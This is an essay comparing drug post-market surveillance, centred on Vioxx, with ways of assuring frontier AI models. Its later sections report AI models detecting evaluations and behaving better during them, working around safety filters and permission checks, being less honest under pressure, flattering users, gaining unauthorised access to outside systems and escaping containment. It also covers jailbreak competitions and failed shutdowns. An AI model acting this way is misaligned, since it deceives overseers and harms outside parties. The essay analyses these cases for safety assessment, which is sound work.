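Some drugs are dangerous mainly in combination with others. The allergy drug Seldane left the US market in the late 1990s because it could fatally disturb the heartbeat, mostly in people who also took a medicine that slowed its breakdown. Suppose 1% of the 1,500 patients in a drug's trials take a second medicine, and the combination seriously harms one person in 50. Only 15 patients take both, so there is a 74% chance that the combination seriously harms no one in the trials.

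### Finding a signal in voluntary reports

Manufacturers must tell the FDA about any serious, unexpected reaction within 15 days of learning of it. Doctors and patients may report whatever they suspect. The agency received 1.2 million new reports in 2016, according to the Congressional Research Service, but these do not show how many people took each drug, so analysts can't use them to calculate how often a reaction occurs. Instead, they look for disproportionality, which means that an illness makes up a larger share of the reports about one drug than of the reports about other drugs. The numbers in this example are invented:

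| | Liver failure | Other problems | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | 2,000 | 498,000 | 500,000 |

Liver failure accounts for 2% of the reports about the new drug and 0.4% of the reports about other drugs. Dividing 2 by 0.4 gives a proportional reporting ratio of 5. The new drug has 20 reports of liver failure, and analysts would expect 4 if the share were the same as for other drugs. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 3.2 to 7.7, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Analysts commonly look more closely when the ratio is at least 2 and there are at least three cases.

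A high ratio is a reason to read the individual reports and look for better evidence. A ratio of 5 does not mean that the drug multiplies the risk of liver failure by five, because the ratio depends on which cases people report. If patients sent in another 1,000 reports about headaches, liver failure would fall to 1% of the drug's reports and the ratio to 2.5, even though the danger to the liver was the same. Press coverage can raise the ratio by prompting doctors to report cases they would have ignored.

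Voluntary reports are most useful when a drug causes a striking, normally rare illness soon after a patient starts taking it. A few cases can then make people suspect the drug within months. Reports are much less useful when a painkiller causes heart attacks in older people, because their doctors have little reason to suspect the drug.

### Searching health records

In 2008 the FDA began work on Sentinel, a system for searching insurance claims and electronic health records, so it would not have to wait for someone to suspect a drug. By 2015 Sentinel had 19 partner organisations with records on 178 million people. If one in 1,000 of those people took a new drug, a reaction that affects one user in 10,000 would appear about 18 times. Analysts know how many people took the drug, so they can calculate the reaction's rate and compare it with the rate among similar patients on another medicine.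 They can often do this in months, because the records already exist.

Without randomisation, however, the two groups may differ in ways that the records don't show. Raymond Gilmartin, then chief executive of the drug company Merck, gave an example at a Senate Finance Committee hearing, published as *FDA, Merck, and Vioxx* (2005). Years of such studies had suggested that hormone replacement therapy protected the heart, but controlled trials then suggested the opposite. Researchers also disagree about how useful Sentinel has been. According to the Congressional Research Service, Sentinel's analyses had informed FDA decisions by 2015, but some researchers still saw little effect in 2017.

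### Follow-up trials, restrictions and withdrawal

If reports and records are not enough to establish whether a drug is dangerous, the FDA can require the company to run a further study or trial. Congress widened this power in 2007. A large randomised trial can detect a modest increase in a common illness, including one that takes years to develop, but the trial may take years too.

The FDA's rules require a new warning on a drug's label once there is reasonable evidence, even without proof, that the drug causes a significant hazard. The most prominent kind is a boxed warning, which has a black border. The FDA can also restrict distribution, for instance by letting only specially trained doctors prescribe the drug or by requiring a laboratory test before each patient receives it. If every patient has to join a register, the agency also learns how many people are taking the drug. These restrictions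 let the FDA keep a useful drug on sale that it would otherwise have to ban.

Few drugs leave the market altogether. At the Senate hearing, the FDA official Sandra Kweder put the long-run withdrawal rate for drugs approved in the United States at 2.7%. In Canada, *How safe are new drugs* counted 22 withdrawals among 528 new substances approved from 1990 to 2009, 19 of them for safety reasons. A company can withdraw a drug within days of deciding to, but the evidence may take years to accumulate, as it did with Merck's painkiller Vioxx.

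### Five years of Vioxx

The FDA approved Vioxx in May 1999, mainly for arthritis and short-term pain. The drug seemed to cause fewer stomach ulcers than older painkillers. About 5,000 patients had taken it in trials, with no sign of extra heart attacks or strokes, according to Kweder's written testimony. But an FDA reviewer had noted a theoretical risk of blood clots and written that a larger database was needed to resolve it.

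Merck was already running a larger trial, VIGOR, which compared a high dose of Vioxx with the older painkiller naproxen in about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis. *NSAID Use Selectively Increases the Risk of Non-Fatal Myocardial Infarction* lists 18 non-fatal heart attacks in the Vioxx group and 4 in the naproxen group. Either Vioxx was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them. A placebo group could have shown which, but VIGOR had none because patients on placebo would have gone without pain relief.

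Merck favoured the explanation that naproxen protected against heart attacks, and cited trials in people with memory problems in which Vioxx looked no worse than placebo. Gurkipal Singh, a Stanford doctor, told the senators that even aspirin prevents only about 20 to 35% of heart attacks. If naproxen prevented 35%, its group would have had about 6 heart attacks without it instead of 4, still far fewer than the 18 in the Vioxx group. If naproxen were that protective and Vioxx were harmless, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 4 would occur by chance only about 3% of the time.

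Merck gave the FDA the VIGOR results in June 2000, but the label did not change until April 2002. Kweder conceded that this was slow, since such changes normally take several months at most. The new label described the heart attacks under "Precautions", not "Warnings", and advised against long-term use of the high dose. Graham (2004) told the senators in *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004* that the change did not affect how often doctors prescribed that dose.

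David Graham, of the FDA's drug safety office, spent nearly three years studying Vioxx in the records of Kaiser Permanente, a Californian health care organisation. *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death* (2005) compared 8,143 people who had suffered a heart attack or sudden cardiac death with similar people who had not. The odds of such an event were 3.58 times as high for people on high doses of Vioxx as for users of the rival drug Celebrex, and 1.47 times as high for people on ordinary doses. The second figure had a 95% confidence interval from 0.99 to 2.17, which left some doubt about the risk at the doses most patients took. The study found no protective effect from naproxen.

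The decisive evidence came from APPROVe, a trial that Merck was running to find out whether Vioxx prevented growths in the colon. It had a placebo group. Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, in *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib in a colorectal adenoma chemoprevention trial*, give these results for heart attacks, strokes and other events caused by clots:

| | Patients | Patient-years | Patients with an event | Rate per 100 patient-years |
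|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vioxx, 25 mg a day | 1,287 | 3,059 | 46 | 1.50 |
| Placebo | 1,299 | 3,327 | 26 | 0.78 |

The event rate on Vioxx was 1.92 times the rate on placebo (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.11). There was about one extra event for every 140 people who took the drug for a year. The difference became apparent only after 18 months. Gilmartin learned of the difference on 24 September 2004, and Merck withdrew Vioxx worldwide on 30 September.

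Kweder defended the wait for a placebo-controlled result, but others thought the existing trials had been enough. *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (2004) combined the randomised trials in the order their results became available, and concluded that the extra risk of heart attack was clear by the end of 2000.

### The dispute over how many people Vioxx harmed

Nobody can count the victims directly, because a heart attack caused by Vioxx looks like any other. Analysts have to multiply an estimate of the extra risk by the amount of the drug people took. Using the Kaiser results, Graham estimated 27,785 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths from 1999 to 2003 (PNHP, *FDA Memo Indicates Vioxx Might Have Contributed to About 27K Heart Attacks*, 2004). He told the Senate that this estimate was extremely conservative, and that the risks in VIGOR and APPROVe implied 88,000 to 139,000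 cases in the United States. The cardiologist Eric Topol estimated up to 160,000 heart attacks and strokes.

Kweder objected that these numbers came from a mathematical model with many assumptions, and Gilmartin said the available data could not support any estimate, as Pink Sheet's *Merck, FDA Dispute Safety Reviewer’s Estimate Of Vioxx-Related Events* reports. One assumption is that ordinary patients had the same extra risk as people in the trials. The higher estimates also depend on when the danger began. If it began only after 18 months, people who took Vioxx for a few weeks had little extra risk, and those estimates are too high. Singh disputed the 18-month figure and said the difference in VIGOR began to appear at about six weeks.

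The number of deaths is more uncertain than the number of heart attacks. Graham thought 30 to 40% of the people affected had probably died, which would mean roughly 26,000 to 56,000 deaths. In the Kaiser records, 27% of all cases were fatal. But Kweder pointed out that the two groups in VIGOR had equal death rates, and overall mortality was also similar in the two groups in APPROVe. Neither trial had enough deaths to rule out a moderate increase.

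### How often new drugs turn out to have serious risks

Vioxx was unusual in its scale, but regulators often discover a serious risk after approval. Downing and colleagues (2017) followed 222 new drugs and biological treatments that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Of these, 71 (32%) later had a new boxed warning, an FDA safety communication or a withdrawal for safety reasons. Fricker, reporting on the study for the cancer news service ecancer, notes that these events were most common for psychiatric treatments and least common for treatments for cancer and blood diseases. The first event typically came 4.2 years after approval.

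In a more recent study, *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval*, Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026) examined 52 cancer drugs that the agency approved from 2011 to 2020 on early signs of benefit. By April 2025, 36 of them (69%) had prompted some safety action, typically within 2.2 years. Most of these actions were ordinary label warnings, which Downing and colleagues did not count. Excluding those warnings, at most 12 drugs (23%) had prompted a safety action, though some of the drugs had been on sale for less than five years.

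These rates also depend on how hard regulators look and how readily they act. Mooghali and colleagues found later safety actions for 12 of the 13 drugs whose mandatory follow-up studies included safety analyses, but for only 24 of the other 39. The extra analyses may have uncovered more harm, or the FDA may have required them for drugs it was already worried about. In Europe, *Inconsistencies among European Union Pharmaceutical Regulator Safety Communications* identified 53 medicines that had been withdrawn or had prompted a safety letter in at least one of four countries, but regulators in all four had acted on only 17.

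### What makes it tolerable to learn after release

Regulators can accept that some of a drug's faults will be found only after it has harmed patients, but nobody would license a reactor on that basis. One reason for the difference is that a dangerous drug usually harms people one at a time. About two million people were taking Vioxx when Merck withdrew it. If they all had the average extra risk measured in APPROVe, each further month on sale would have caused about 1,200 more heart attacks, strokes and similar events. That harm is serious, but it builds up gradually, so acting a month earlier would have prevented a month's harm. Antibiotics are a partial exception, because overuse breeds resistant bacteria that can infect people who never took the drug.

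Regulators also need a comparison group. They could not interpret the number of heart attacks among Vioxx users without knowing how many similar people had heart attacks without taking the drug, and the lack of a placebo group in VIGOR helped prolong the argument for four years. Health records can often provide a comparison because new drugs spread gradually and many patients stay on older ones. If almost everyone adopted a product within weeks, as could happen with an AI model, analysts would have to compare its users with people in earlier years, when much else was different.

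The third condition is that someone can stop the supply and is willing to do so promptly. This condition went unmet for more than two years with Rezulin, a diabetes drug that could cause fatal liver failure. Graham testified that it left the British market in December 1997 but remained on sale in the United States until March 2000. Safer diabetes drugs were available, but the FDA relied on measures to manage Rezulin's risk, which Graham called "utterly ineffective". He believed the delay had probably led to thousands of deaths and severe injuries, and blamed a conflict of interest in which the office that had approved a drug also decided whether to act against it. Kweder, who worked in that office, thought the system worked very well but had no objection to an independent office for drug safety.

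## Applying the same steps to a frontier AI model

In the United States, the company that trains a frontier AI model decides whether it is safe to release, a decision the FDA makes for drugs. The largest developers already take some version of most of the steps that engineers and drug regulators take. They describe these steps in documents such as OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) and the *Risk Report* (2026) from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

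### Stating where the model is meant to work

ABB could state the application domain of a boiling formula as a minimum and a maximum for each of six variables. Requests to a language model have no such variables, because people ask about anything, in dozens of languages, and the model may be able to browse the web, edit files or direct other models. If a developer sorts requests by ten subjects, ten languages, ten sets of tools and ten lengths of task, there are 10,000 combinations, and 3,000 test requests would leave at least 7,000 of them untested.

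Developers therefore define the domain partly by what they block. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) describes one trained network that the company releases in two forms. Anyone can use Fable, which has filters against high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser filters, and Anthropic gives direct access only to people and organisations it has vetted. In the first version of Fable, an older model answered requests that triggered the filters, according to ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class AI model*. Some reactor codes similarly stop when a calculation leaves the approved range.

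A reactor code only has to compare a number with a limit, while Fable's filters have to classify requests by their purpose. They sometimes flag harmless requests and miss harmful ones. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes early figures from Anthropic showing that fewer than 5% of sessions fell back to the older model. Interconnects thought the filters looked quite sensitive. But ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic had found a gap in its filtering of chemical and biological requests, which had gone unnoticed for eleven months.

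The domain also changes when the model gets access to more systems and data. Before a public release, OpenAI lets its staff use a new model in their ordinary work, where it can reach the internet, the company's messages and its source code. OpenAI regards this as a major change in risk, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表*, 2026). Companies that build products on someone else's model have less control. Lee and colleagues point out that the supplier may update the model without notice, which leaves the product's owner using a system that nobody assessed.

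### Forecasting what the next model will be able to do

AI researchers have an empirical correlation between the computing power used to train a network and the errors it makes in predicting text, and it works about as well as the pipe formula. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had forecast GPT-4's final error from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. But a safety team needs to know what the model will be able to do, which is harder to forecast. In the same report, OpenAI said that larger models had done steadily worse on one reasoning test until GPT-4 did very well.

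OpenAI wants developers to agree on safety thresholds based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the company would also use other tests and has not decided the exact threshold.

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, fits a trend that is closer to what people want to know. It times skilled people on a range of software tasks, then estimates how long a task has to be before a model succeeds only half the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had reached about 50 minutes. Extending the trend by nine months gives:

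50 × 2^(9/7) ≈ 122 minutes, or about 2 hours

Claude Opus 4.5 came out nine months later, and METR's first estimate for it was 4 hours 49 minutes. The paper had also mentioned a faster trend in the most recent models, with a doubling time of about four months. Extending that trend would have given about 4 hours, which is much closer. METR's estimate was itself uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from under 2 hours to over 20, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the new model.

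Anthropic has the same trouble with its own tests. According to ai.rud.is, the company's best task-based evaluations have saturated, meaning models now score too close to the maximum for the results to separate them. Different measures can also give conflicting results for the same model. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* compares Mythos 5 with Model 2, a stronger model that Anthropic uses only internally. On Anthropic's general capability index, Model 2 is 1.5 points ahead, or about a month of normal progress. On a test of how well a model could stand in for the company's researchers, the score rose from 50.3% to 62.8%, which Mowshowitz calls a big jump. A developer who relied on the index would have expected little change in the ability that matters most for automated research.

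Anthropic says one limitation of its risk assessment is that capabilities "might change suddenly with scale." A pipe may also behave differently outside the range in which it was tested, but engineers can usually stay inside that range, while developers of frontier models extrapolate every time they train a more capable one.

### Setting a margin below a dangerous capability

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities, High and Critical. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches High until safeguards have reduced the risk enough. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported early signs that a coming model, Astra, might reach Critical for cybersecurity. Two weeks later, OpenAI's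 *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra had reached Critical. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

A threshold like this marks the point at which the company needs more protection. The company also needs a test that gives a warning before that point. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, called for testing models after every fourfold increase in effective computing power, with warning levels low enough to leave a sixfold buffer. Suppose a dangerous capability appears at 600 units of computing power. The warning signs should then be visible from 100 units, and a company that tests at 40, 160 and 640 units will see them at 160. Because six is more than four, at least one test always falls inside the buffer. The scheme fails if the capability appears suddenly, or if the test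 doesn't detect its early signs. Anthropic has revised the policy many times since, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, includes regular risk reports.

Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each of its critical capability levels. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, but the company judged that it had not reached the critical level.

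None of these margins has a confidence figure like the 95/95 limit for reactor fuel. Reactor engineers can calculate one because they have hundreds of tests that ended in a boiling crisis. To do the same for AI, developers would need test scores for many models and a measurement of the real harm each one caused. Nobody wants to collect those data for biological weapons, because the harm would have to occur first.

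Anthropic instead states its conclusions in words. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". An outside review, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, concluded that the evidence in the previous report, from February 2026, did not adequately support a rating of "very low" for automated research.

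A company can also change its own thresholds. Anthropic reworded two of them in the August report. Mowshowitz thought the new wording for automated research was fine but worried that the biological weapons threshold had become too narrow, because it covered only a model's ability to replace scarce human experts. Mowshowitz also expects any developer to rewrite a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. Rewriting may sometimes be justified, but a reactor vendor who wants a lower limit has to persuade the Nuclear Regulatory Commission first.

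Margins are easier to set on a filter. A developer can test the filter on harmful and harmless requests and adjust the threshold at which it blocks a request. Anthropic chose what it calls a "wider safety margin" for cybersecurity in Fable 5.1 and accepted that the filters would block some harmless work.

### Provoking failures on purpose

Red-teaming is the closest AI counterpart to the explosive charge in the F-1 engine. OpenAI uses an automated system to attack its most advanced models before release, and brings in outside testers for the most capable ones. Anthropic found no bypass of Fable 5.1's safeguards serious enough to rate as critical. But the F-1's engineers could choose the size of the charge and time the engine's recovery in milliseconds. Nobody has a comparable scale for how hard a request pushes a model, so claims that a model withstood an attack are difficult to compare with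 each other.

Developers can also disturb a model by training it further. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. When asked a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the retrained model gave answers hostile to people or otherwise harmful about 20% of the time, while the original model almost never did. A small change in one area had produced a large response in another, which a developer who tested only the model's code would have missed.

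This kind of test matters most when a company publishes a model's weights, because anyone can then retrain the model. Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, it trained a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The copy stayed below the High threshold. Like the F-1's stability rating, this result covers only disturbances similar to those tested, and someone with a better training method might produce a more dangerous model.

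Feakins and colleagues object to relying on such tests for a more basic reason, which is that safety cases for AI tend to treat a model as safe because its developer could not find a fault just before release, and neglect earlier decisions about how to build and train it. One such decision is to remove dangerous material from the training data, which GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* lists among five current safeguards.

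### What 3,000 harmless answers can show

Suppose a developer checks a model's answers to 3,000 randomly chosen real user requests and finds none harmful. By the 3/*n* rule, the model gives harmful answers to less than about 0.1% of such requests, with 95% confidence. If people send 10 million requests a day, this still allows up to 10,000 harmful answers a day. To lower that limit to one a day, the developer would need 30 million harmless answers in a row. Three days of traffic would supply enough requests, but people could not read that many answers, so another model would have to grade them.

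This limit depends on how accurately the answers are marked. If the marker overlooks half of all harmful answers, the limit doubles to 0.2%. A sample of this size can also miss rare behaviour. When Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found that the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks to finish a task in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. Even at a rate of 0.01%, a sample of 3,000 has only a 26% chance of including at least one case.

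This limit, like the one for the self-driving taxi in snow, applies only to the mix of uses in the test. Suppose the model fails only on long tasks that involve tools, and fails on 5% of those. If one request in 100 is such a task, the overall failure rate is 0.05%, and a test of 3,000 requests has a 22% chance of finding no failures. If such tasks grow to 30% of requests, the rate rises to 1.5%, or 150,000 failures a day, even though nobody has changed the model.

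People who want a harmful answer weaken the limit even more, because they search for requests that get one. Suppose one wording in 5,000 gets past the safeguards. A test of 3,000 random wordings has a 55% chance of missing all of them. An attacker who tries 5,000 has a 63% chance of finding at least one, and can then reuse and share it. The failure rate for that attacker's later requests could be close to 100%, and the test on ordinary requests puts no limit on that rate.

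*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al.) describes a public competition in 2025 in which participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI agents to break their rules. Just over 60,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3%, but every agent broke its rules, and attackers could elicit most of the forbidden behaviours within 10 to 100 attempts.

### When the model can tell that it is a test

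A frontier model may detect an evaluation and behave better than it otherwise would, whereas a rocket engine responds to an explosive charge the same way whether or not the result will decide its approval.

Needham and colleagues measured test awareness in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They gave models 1,000 prompts and conversations from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated a randomly chosen test as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real conversation 83% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, and people scored 92%.

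This ability sometimes affects behaviour. Schoen and colleagues (2025), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained models not to act covertly against their instructions. In tests, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. After training, the models also mentioned more often in their written reasoning that they might be in a test. When the researchers altered that reasoning, covert actions became rarer if it described the situation as a test and more common if it did not. Part of the improvement might therefore disappear in real use.

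Anthropic found something similar in an automated audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the model's output expressed suspicion of a test in about 13% of conversations. When researchers suppressed the internal signals connected with this suspicion, some kinds of misbehaviour increased. In February 2026 Apollo Research did not give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, because the model's output mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been hard to interpret.

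Suppose a model recognises a fraction *a* of tests and never misbehaves in those. If *n* tests produce no failure, the limit on its failure rate in real use becomes about:

3 / ((1 − *a*) × *n*)

If the model recognises 90% of tests, 3,000 harmless answers give an upper limit of 1% on the rate of harmful answers, instead of 0.1%. If it recognises every test, they give no limit. A developer cannot work out *a*, the share of tests the model recognises, from the harmless answers alone, and would underestimate it if the model recognised tests without mentioning this in its output.

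Anthropic argues that test awareness only partly weakens its assessment. Mowshowitz replies that test awareness matters more if the model is dangerous. A well-behaved model acts the same way whether or not it recognises a test, so its test results are accurate. A model that conceals bad behaviour has a reason to look for signs of a test, so the evidence is weakest when the model is dangerous, which is the case the developer is trying to rule out.

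Regulators have met this problem in machines that contain software. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. Researchers fitted instruments to cars in ordinary driving and found that some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. OpenAI similarly tests a new model by replaying records of its staff's real programming work with it and observing how it behaves. Such tests are harder for the model to recognise than invented ones, but they cover only the kinds of work already in the records.

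A model may also mistake reality for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The evaluators had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but had connected them to the internet by mistake. Developers who teach a model to expect tests everywhere may make it more likely to mistake a real situation for a test.

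### Comparing a new version with an accepted one

AI developers replace their models every few months, and a new model may be better in some ways and worse in others, which an average score would not show. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than its predecessors to ignore explicit instructions or to claim falsely that it had finished a task. But it was less honest under pressure, and it gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did.

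A small update can also have large effects. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them far too readily. Before the release, OpenAI had compared it with the old version on its standard tests and in a trial with a small share of users, who seemed to like it. A few expert testers said that something felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway and withdrew it within days. The user trial was a sound experiment, but it measured the wrong outcome, like a heart drug trial that counted only extra heartbeats.

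Comparison is often the only way to assess an AI system, because many of the questions put to it have no agreed right answer. Lee and colleagues describe arguments that a system is no worse than the people or software it would replace, even if nobody certified those. For example, a government office could compare an AI system for assessing bids with its existing panel of officials. If the two agree on most bids, the office knows that switching would change few assessments, but it still doesn't know whether either is fair.

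Developers make the same kind of argument about new models. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (24 July 2026) relied partly on a comparison with Fable 5, whose alignment risk Anthropic had rated as very low. Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new worrying tendencies. Three weeks later, Anthropic raised its general estimate to "low" because of the cybersecurity incidents. If a developer has underestimated the risk of the accepted model, a new model can be just as safe as that one and still be less safe than the developer believed.

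Comparing each new version only with the last can also let standards slip. If a developer accepts any version whose failure rate is no more than 5% higher than the previous one's, a difference too small for most tests to detect, ten versions could raise the rate by 63% (1.05¹⁰ = 1.63). The developer can guard against this by keeping an old version and comparing every new model with it as well.

### Releasing in stages

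Staged release is now common. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its first Mythos model to selected partners, including Microsoft, Amazon and Cisco. It later released Fable 5 to the public with filters and kept Mythos 5 for a few trusted partners. In November, it let organisations apply for access through expanded vetting programmes (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). OpenAI divides the process into research, internal use and public release, with a safety review before each move to the next stage.

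Drug companies start with a few volunteers because only the volunteers are likely to suffer if something goes wrong. An AI model can harm outsiders while the company is still testing it. In July 2026, OpenAI models got out of an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The main model involved was a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, so a pre-release review would not have covered it.

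The early stages can be more demanding than the later ones. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI gives this as a reason for strict controls on research, where it may run much larger systems than its customers do. It used 10,000 agents together on the Navier–Stokes problem. During training, models also take huge numbers of actions that no person reviews individually, before their safety training is complete. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

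Staged exposure worked in a case that OpenAI describes. During internal use, a new model took a series of steps that each looked acceptable but together led to something its users would not have approved. The company withdrew the model, rebuilt the safeguards and turned the incidents into new tests.

### Collecting incidents and stopping the model

California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. US drug companies also have 15 days to report serious, unexpected reactions. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the California law lets companies design their own precautions but gives the government ways to check them. The paper describes the law partly as a way to produce evidence for later laws, and notes that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

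AI developers have an advantage over drug regulators because they can often keep a record of every use and calculate how often something happens, but they still have to know what to search for. Anthropic found the first three of its four cybersecurity incidents by scanning about 141,000 records of evaluations in which it thought Claude might have had internet access. If each incident corresponded to one record, the rate was about one in 47,000, and a random sample of 3,000 records would have had only a 6% chance of including any. The scan missed a set of records that contained the fourth incident. Anthropic then searched 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

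Outsiders usually depend on companies and journalists for this information. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor that collects news stories about AI and uses software to classify them. One entry, *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), is about the publication of a risk report, so counting such entries would measure press coverage as much as harm.

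Some developers now give outside assessors access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations that will work inside the company, including METR and Apollo Research. How independent these assessors are depends on the terms they work under. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked only from Anthropic's internal report and that the company could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

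An AI company can switch off a model on its own computers much faster than a drug company can recall a drug, if the switch works. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model reached the internet from an environment that should have been closed. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models until 1 October, and has since built a central system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds. Such a system cannot stop a model whose weights are on other people's computers.

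### Licensing AI models like drugs

Some researchers would take the final decision away from the developer. In *Safe before sale* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, recommended oversight modelled on the FDA. Developers of the most advanced models would have to prove to a regulator that a model was safe enough to pass each approval gate. The regulator would have access to the evidence and the model, and would continue to monitor the model after release.

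In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell argue that simply copying drug approval would suit frontier AI badly. A drug is a fixed substance, but other companies can retrain an AI model, give it tools or combine it with other software, so a regulator would struggle to define what it had approved. Nobody can put probabilities on some of the harms, and the harms may also spread beyond the product's users, as with a contagious disease. Carpenter and Ezell remain open to approval, but recommend learning from other kinds of AI regulation first, while researchers improve the tests that approval would depend on.

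Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, rejected licensing more firmly in 2023. They argued that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls too quickly for a government to keep unlicensed models out of circulation for long, and that licences would protect the few companies that could afford them. The first argument is weaker for the most capable models, which only a handful of companies can train at any one time. Even a delay could give others time to fix the flaws that such a model might exploit.

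A regulator would also have to decide which uses to approve. The FDA weighs benefit against harm for the patients described on a label, and a general-purpose model has no such label. An agency could license a model for programming and refuse it for laboratory work, but it would then depend on filters to keep users within the licence.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal, draws on nuclear and biological safety instead. Government agencies would define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards that each level requires. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, as federal inspectors do at nuclear plants. Each use would not need separate approval, but the government would still need tests to determine the right level for a model.

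Developers can also release new versions of a model faster than a regulator could review them if each review took as long as a drug's. The FDA aims to complete a standard review of a new drug in ten months. Anthropic published its assessment of Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and introduced Fable 5.2 about ten weeks later, on 9 November. If a ten-month review of Fable 5.1 had begun on 1 September and new versions kept arriving at that pace, Anthropic would have introduced four more before the review ended.

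## Whether these cases weaken the argument from missing regularities

AI developers have much more trouble extending test results to real use than engineers and drug regulators do. Writers who doubt that anyone can assure AI attribute this to missing regularities, and their argument has two versions.

The strong version requires mechanistic prediction, or derivation from mechanism:

1. Nobody can assure a system without mechanistic prediction.
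2. Nobody can predict a large trained network in this way.
3. So nobody can assure one.

The weak version asks for less:

1. Nobody can assure a system without some regularity that carries test results over to real use.
2. Trained networks have no such regularity for the behaviour that matters.
3. So nobody can assure them against that behaviour.

### Why the strong version fails

Engineers and regulators regularly do what the strong version of the argument rules out. Engineers choose pumps using a friction factor fitted to measurements, and regulators license reactor fuel using boiling formulas that nobody has derived from theory. The engineers of the F-1 rocket engine qualified its baffles without settling how they worked. The FDA approved lithium without knowing how it worked, and London later used lithium as an example in defending unexplained medical AI.

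Worden judges a theory by its "Bayesian balance", the information in the data it accounts for minus the information needed to state it. A fitted formula can do very well on this measure, so even Worden does not quite require derivation. For example, turbulent friction factors mostly lie between about 0.008 and 0.1, a range of about 13 steps of plus or minus 10%. Recording which step a measurement falls in takes about 3.7 bits, so 1,000 measurements contain about 3,700 bits. Colebrook's formula predicts them to within about 10% and takes only a few hundred bits to write down.

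A complete theory of a large network fails the same test, because listing a trillion weights at 16 bits each takes 16 trillion bits. But a safety case rarely needs a complete theory. The claim that a model refuses to help with nerve agents takes one sentence to state, and 10,000 recorded refusals could supply up to 10,000 bits of support. Worden would reply that a tiny change in the input might completely change the output, so the refusals give no reason to expect another. That reply now depends on whether a pattern in the tests extends to untried requests, which is the weak version's concern, and no longer on whether anyone can derive the model's behaviour.

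### Which patterns may be projected

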